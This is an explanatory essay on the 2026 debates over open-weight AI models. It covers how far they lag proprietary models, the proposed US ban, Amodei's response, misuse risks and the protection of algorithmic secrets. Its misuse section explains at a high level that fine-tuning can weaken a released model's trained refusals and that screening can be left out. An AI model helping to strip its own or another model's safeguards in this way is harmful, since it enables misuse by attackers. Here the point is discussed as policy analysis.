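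Raschka's 2023 warning about leaked test questions applies most to public benchmarks. A 2026 comparison covered nine public and eight private benchmarks. For a series of scores on each benchmark, it measured the time between the first proprietary model to reach that score and the first open-weight model to do so. The lag was roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

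Some of that difference may have other causes. People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models so that the developer doesn't see the questions, and a faulty setup can lower a model's score. Several of the "private" benchmarks also weren't fully private, and owners of proprietary models had seen material from some of them. Still, Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and that its own figure may therefore be too low. Raschka's calculation uses one overall score for each model, so it can't show whether Kimi's lag would still be 64 days on fully private questions.

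The estimates differ on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on cybersecurity through most of 2025, so by its tests the lag has narrowed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies a calculation like Raschka's to the Intelligence Index and finds a drop from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, however, the lag was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. DeepSeek released V3 and its far stronger reasoning model, R1, less than a month apart, so the lag shrinks if the trend starts from V3 but can easily grow if it starts from R1.

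All these comparisons use proprietary models that outsiders could test. Raschka ends his post with the caveat that "labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models". If Anthropic had a model at Kimi's level a month before it released Claude Fable 5.1, then Moonshot's release of the weights trailed Anthropic's internal models by about three months and its public models by 64 days.

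## The 2026 dispute over restricting open models and research secrets

In July 2026, the small lead of American proprietary models over Chinese open-weight ones became a political issue. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) says that independent measures placed it within one generation of the best American models. On 20 July, Axios reported that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

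Microsoft organised the industry's response, an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI joined later, but Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Moonshot released K3's weights the same day.

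According to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), a Gizmodo article, the Trump administration threatened sanctions on Chinese labs over distillation, a way of copying a model by training another on its outputs. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and backed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Moonshot kept publishing weights, including those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

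Raschka published his notes on Kimi K3's architecture on 28 July, the day after the weights came out. In 2023 he had complained about people lobbying against open-source AI, but none of the 2026 entries in his *Blog and Notes* is about the letter, a ban, licensing or misuse, judging by their titles and summaries. Distillation appears only as a topic in his video course. The arguments about bans and misuse that follow come from other people.

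### What Anthropic and the letter disagree about

Amodei thinks a ban would address neither of the dangers that worry him. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for war or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, so stopping American businesses from downloading a different one would not help. His second fear is misuse by criminals and terrorists, but a ban would restrict law-abiding American companies, which are unlikely to be the ones misusing models.

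In Anthropic's reply, he also proposes that the US keep powerful chips out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and supports exempting less capable models from the tests.

The two sides disagree less about distillation than they seem to. The letter describes it as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with misappropriation. Amodei objects to large-scale operations that extract abilities from American models, and he agrees with the letter that targeted legal and commercial rules should deal with them. Raschka used a permitted form of distillation in 2024, when he generated training examples with Llama 3.1.

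The disagreement is over safety. According to the letter, closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders don't notice, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The letter also argues that open weights let many more people look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and he wants tests to settle the question.

Both sides have money at stake. Free models compete with Anthropic's products, while Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sell the chips or computing power that people need to run those models.

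Xe Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, argues that advocating "what amounts to a ban" is the same as advocating a ban. Whether mandatory testing amounts to a ban depends on the standard. If a regulator required a model's safeguards to withstand fine-tuning by a determined user, and no developer knew how to achieve that, no capable open-weight model could pass, even if the law never mentioned open weights. A regulator that tested only for dangerous abilities would approve a strong model that had none. Amodei hasn't called for a ban, but his proposal could have the effect of one above some level of capability.

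Much of Raschka's work with models would probably fall below that level. On 4 December he was testing a Qwen4 model with 35 billion weights on a desktop machine. But a threshold based on ability would not correspond exactly to model size. In June he wrote about VibeThinker-3B, a model with 3 billion weights whose makers reported large gains in reasoning from further training.

Sharma raises a different objection. She compares the Chinese releases to Huawei's strategy in telecoms, in which the supplier gives something away, sells the products around it and ends up with customers who depend on it. This challenges one of Raschka's reasons for valuing open models since 2023, which is that they reduce dependence on big companies. A company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it whatever Moonshot decides, unlike a customer of a proprietary service. But if it builds its products around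 Kimi and cannot train a replacement, it still relies on Moonshot for the next version.

### The misuse objection

The safety objection to open models starts from their developers' having less control over them. The owner of a proprietary model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with separate programs, suspend abusive accounts, and withdraw the model if all of these fail. Once the weights are public, only the trained refusals are certain to come with them. Whoever runs the model can leave out the screening programs, and there are no accounts to suspend.

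Further training can also weaken the refusals, since training produced them. Fine-tuning, which is central to Raschka's case for custom models, teaches a model whatever behavior the examples show. The developer can't fix this by releasing a better version, because other people still have the old files.

Amodei worries that in biology, capable models will help attackers more than defenders. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and deliver even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme.

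The objection applies even if no current open-weight model is that dangerous, because one release above the threshold would be enough. If open-weight models keep trailing proprietary ones by a few months, as Raschka's figures suggest, a dangerous ability in the best proprietary models would soon be available without safeguards. But Amodei's biological case is a forecast, and he says testing should decide whether open models add to the risk.

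The letter's claim about defenders is much more plausible for software than for biology. Software defenders can often fix a flaw in days, an advantage doctors lack. Open-weight models also trail the best proprietary models by several months on hacking tests, which gives people with the proprietary models some time to find weaknesses first. Defenders still have to get the fixes installed, and many organisations are slow to do so.

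A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data. This has an advantage over training the model to refuse, because a user who removed the refusals would still have to supply the missing knowledge. Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for more specialised knowledge, because much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving, which developers want their models to learn. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as another possible way to make open-weight models safer.

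If safeguards can't be relied on after a model is released, the model has to be checked beforehand. This is a good argument for Amodei's tests, but an American law can't compel Moonshot to run them, and people anywhere can download its weights. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks such an agreement may be possible for biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them.

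Raschka has written about release checks, though apparently without connecting them to open weights. In a note of 14 September titled *Pacing != Pacing Development* ("!=" means "is not equal to"), he treats the pacing of AI models as a framework for such checks and discusses the competitive pressure around releases. "Pacing" had been in the news since 28 July, when 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI development. Amodei (2026) uses the word more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators examine the training process as well as the finished product.

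### Raschka's note on algorithmic secrets

On 1 December, Raschka addressed another part of the dispute in a note titled *What Counts as an Algorithmic Secret in LLM Research?* He summarises it as his take on Amodei's call to protect such secrets and on "how frontier LLMs benefit from publicly shared research". He was probably responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the day before.

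An algorithmic secret is a method that a company has developed but not published. Amodei had been asking for government help in guarding such secrets since at least March 2025, when he said that spies, probably from China, were almost certainly targeting companies like his. He said some of the secrets were worth $100 million and were "a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*.

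Something so short can be worth so much because finding it is expensive. In November, Raschka compared several published ways of setting the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. One common method, cosine decay, lowers the rate along a curve. Leaving out the initial warm-up and letting the rate fall to zero, the rate at step *t* of a run with *T* steps is

*r* = *r*ₘₐₓ × ½(1 + cos(π*t*/*T*))

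The learning rate is half its maximum midway through and zero at the end, so the developer has to choose the length of the run in advance. A second method holds the rate steady for most of the run and lowers it only near the end, so the developer can choose the length later. A third never lowers the rate and instead averages several saved copies of the weights. Each takes a few lines of code. But if a company had to spend $10 million on each of ten large training runs to learn which variant worked best, it would have spent $100 million on a result that a rival could copy in minutes.

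Stealing a model's weights means moving a very large file, whereas an employee can remember a formula. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights, for example, would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Stolen weights also lose value when a better model appears, while a stolen method can still improve the next model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought the theft of GPT-4's weights would matter little, but that AI companies were already developing the methods behind much more powerful systems and needed to guard them immediately.

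Publishing weights and publishing methods therefore give outsiders different things, and selling access gives them something else again.

| What the developer offers | What outsiders get | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the code to run them | A working model and its architecture | Data and training recipe |
| A paper about a method | An idea to use in their own training | Weights and anything the paper omits |
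| Paid access only | Outputs, which may be usable for distillation | Weights, architecture and recipe |

An open-weight release reveals some methods because the code has to work, which is how Raschka found the unusual scaling step in Gemma 3. But he attributes most differences in performance to data and training recipes, which the weights don't reveal. If he is right, the most valuable secrets are largely safe even when a company publishes its weights, and a government could protect them without restricting open-weight models.

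Amodei's case for protecting methods fits his case for chip controls, because a method that halves the computation needed for training helps a Chinese lab as much as doubling its chips. He makes a similar point about distillation, which he says lets China build better models than its chips would ordinarily allow. However, secrecy can't preserve the whole American lead. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that several other factors were at least as important as distillation in helping Chinese companies keep up, including that their engineers "are genuinely innovative". She also warned that hackers and insiders could take algorithmic secrets from American companies, so she agrees with Amodei that these secrets need protection.

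Raschka's architecture notes show how much open-weight developers borrow from each other. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro uses a form of attention from its competitor DeepSeek, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines attention methods from Moonshot and DeepSeek. On 21 November, Raschka published a timeline of architecture ideas since 2021 to show how American and Chinese open-weight models build on each other. A similar timeline would be harder to draw for proprietary models because their owners keep the designs private, but those models plainly owe a good deal to public research too. The "T" in GPT stands for transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017.

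This reliance on public research makes it hard to say where a secret begins. Lawfare, a law and national security publication, explains that a trade secret must be secret and must be commercially valuable because it is secret. A published method doesn't qualify. An unpublished finding about which learning rate works best could, as could the knowledge that a promising idea fails. A new application of a method known from another industry might also qualify. A company can therefore own a trade secret that consists mostly of public ideas and one private discovery about how to combine them.

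In *The World Is Something We Make*, Ben Recht (2026) makes a broader case for sharing methods. Drawing on an essay by David Donoho, he argues that machine learning advanced because researchers shared tasks, code and benchmarks and competed openly to improve on each other's results. He traces this pattern from digit recognition at Bell Labs in the 1960s to the prediction of protein structures. This is good evidence that openness speeds up progress, but it won't reassure Amodei, who wants the most advanced models to improve more slowly. The leading companies now keep many of their methods private, yet Amodei says their progress has accelerated sharply since the summer. Those companies can still read everything that others publish, so their success doesn't show that the field would do as well if everyone stopped publishing.

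In *Part 2*, Amodei hopes that companies will still publish safety techniques so that competitors can adopt them. But the same technique can serve both safety and capability. In 2017 he co-wrote a safety research paper on training AI systems from human preferences, and versions of that method later helped turn language models into useful chatbots. The method would have been hard to classify under a rule that kept capability methods secret and released safety methods.

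Strong protection would also burden companies. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain a company's methods and sets out five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. The main defence is to let each employee know only part of the work. At the higher levels, companies would need isolated computer systems and substantial restrictions on ordinary research. RAND leaves it to each organisation to decide which methods justify this. Protecting weights can also delay development. According to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended.

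"Protecting" a secret can mean preventing its theft or preventing its publication, and the difference matters a lot for Raschka's own work. With better security at Anthropic, he would lose nothing he has now, and such security would be compatible with his 2023 view that demanding companies' trade secrets may be unreasonable. Restrictions on what researchers may publish would affect him directly, even if they didn't cover open weights. He could still read the architecture from the code, but companies' papers, which he already finds short on technical detail about training, would contain even less of it.
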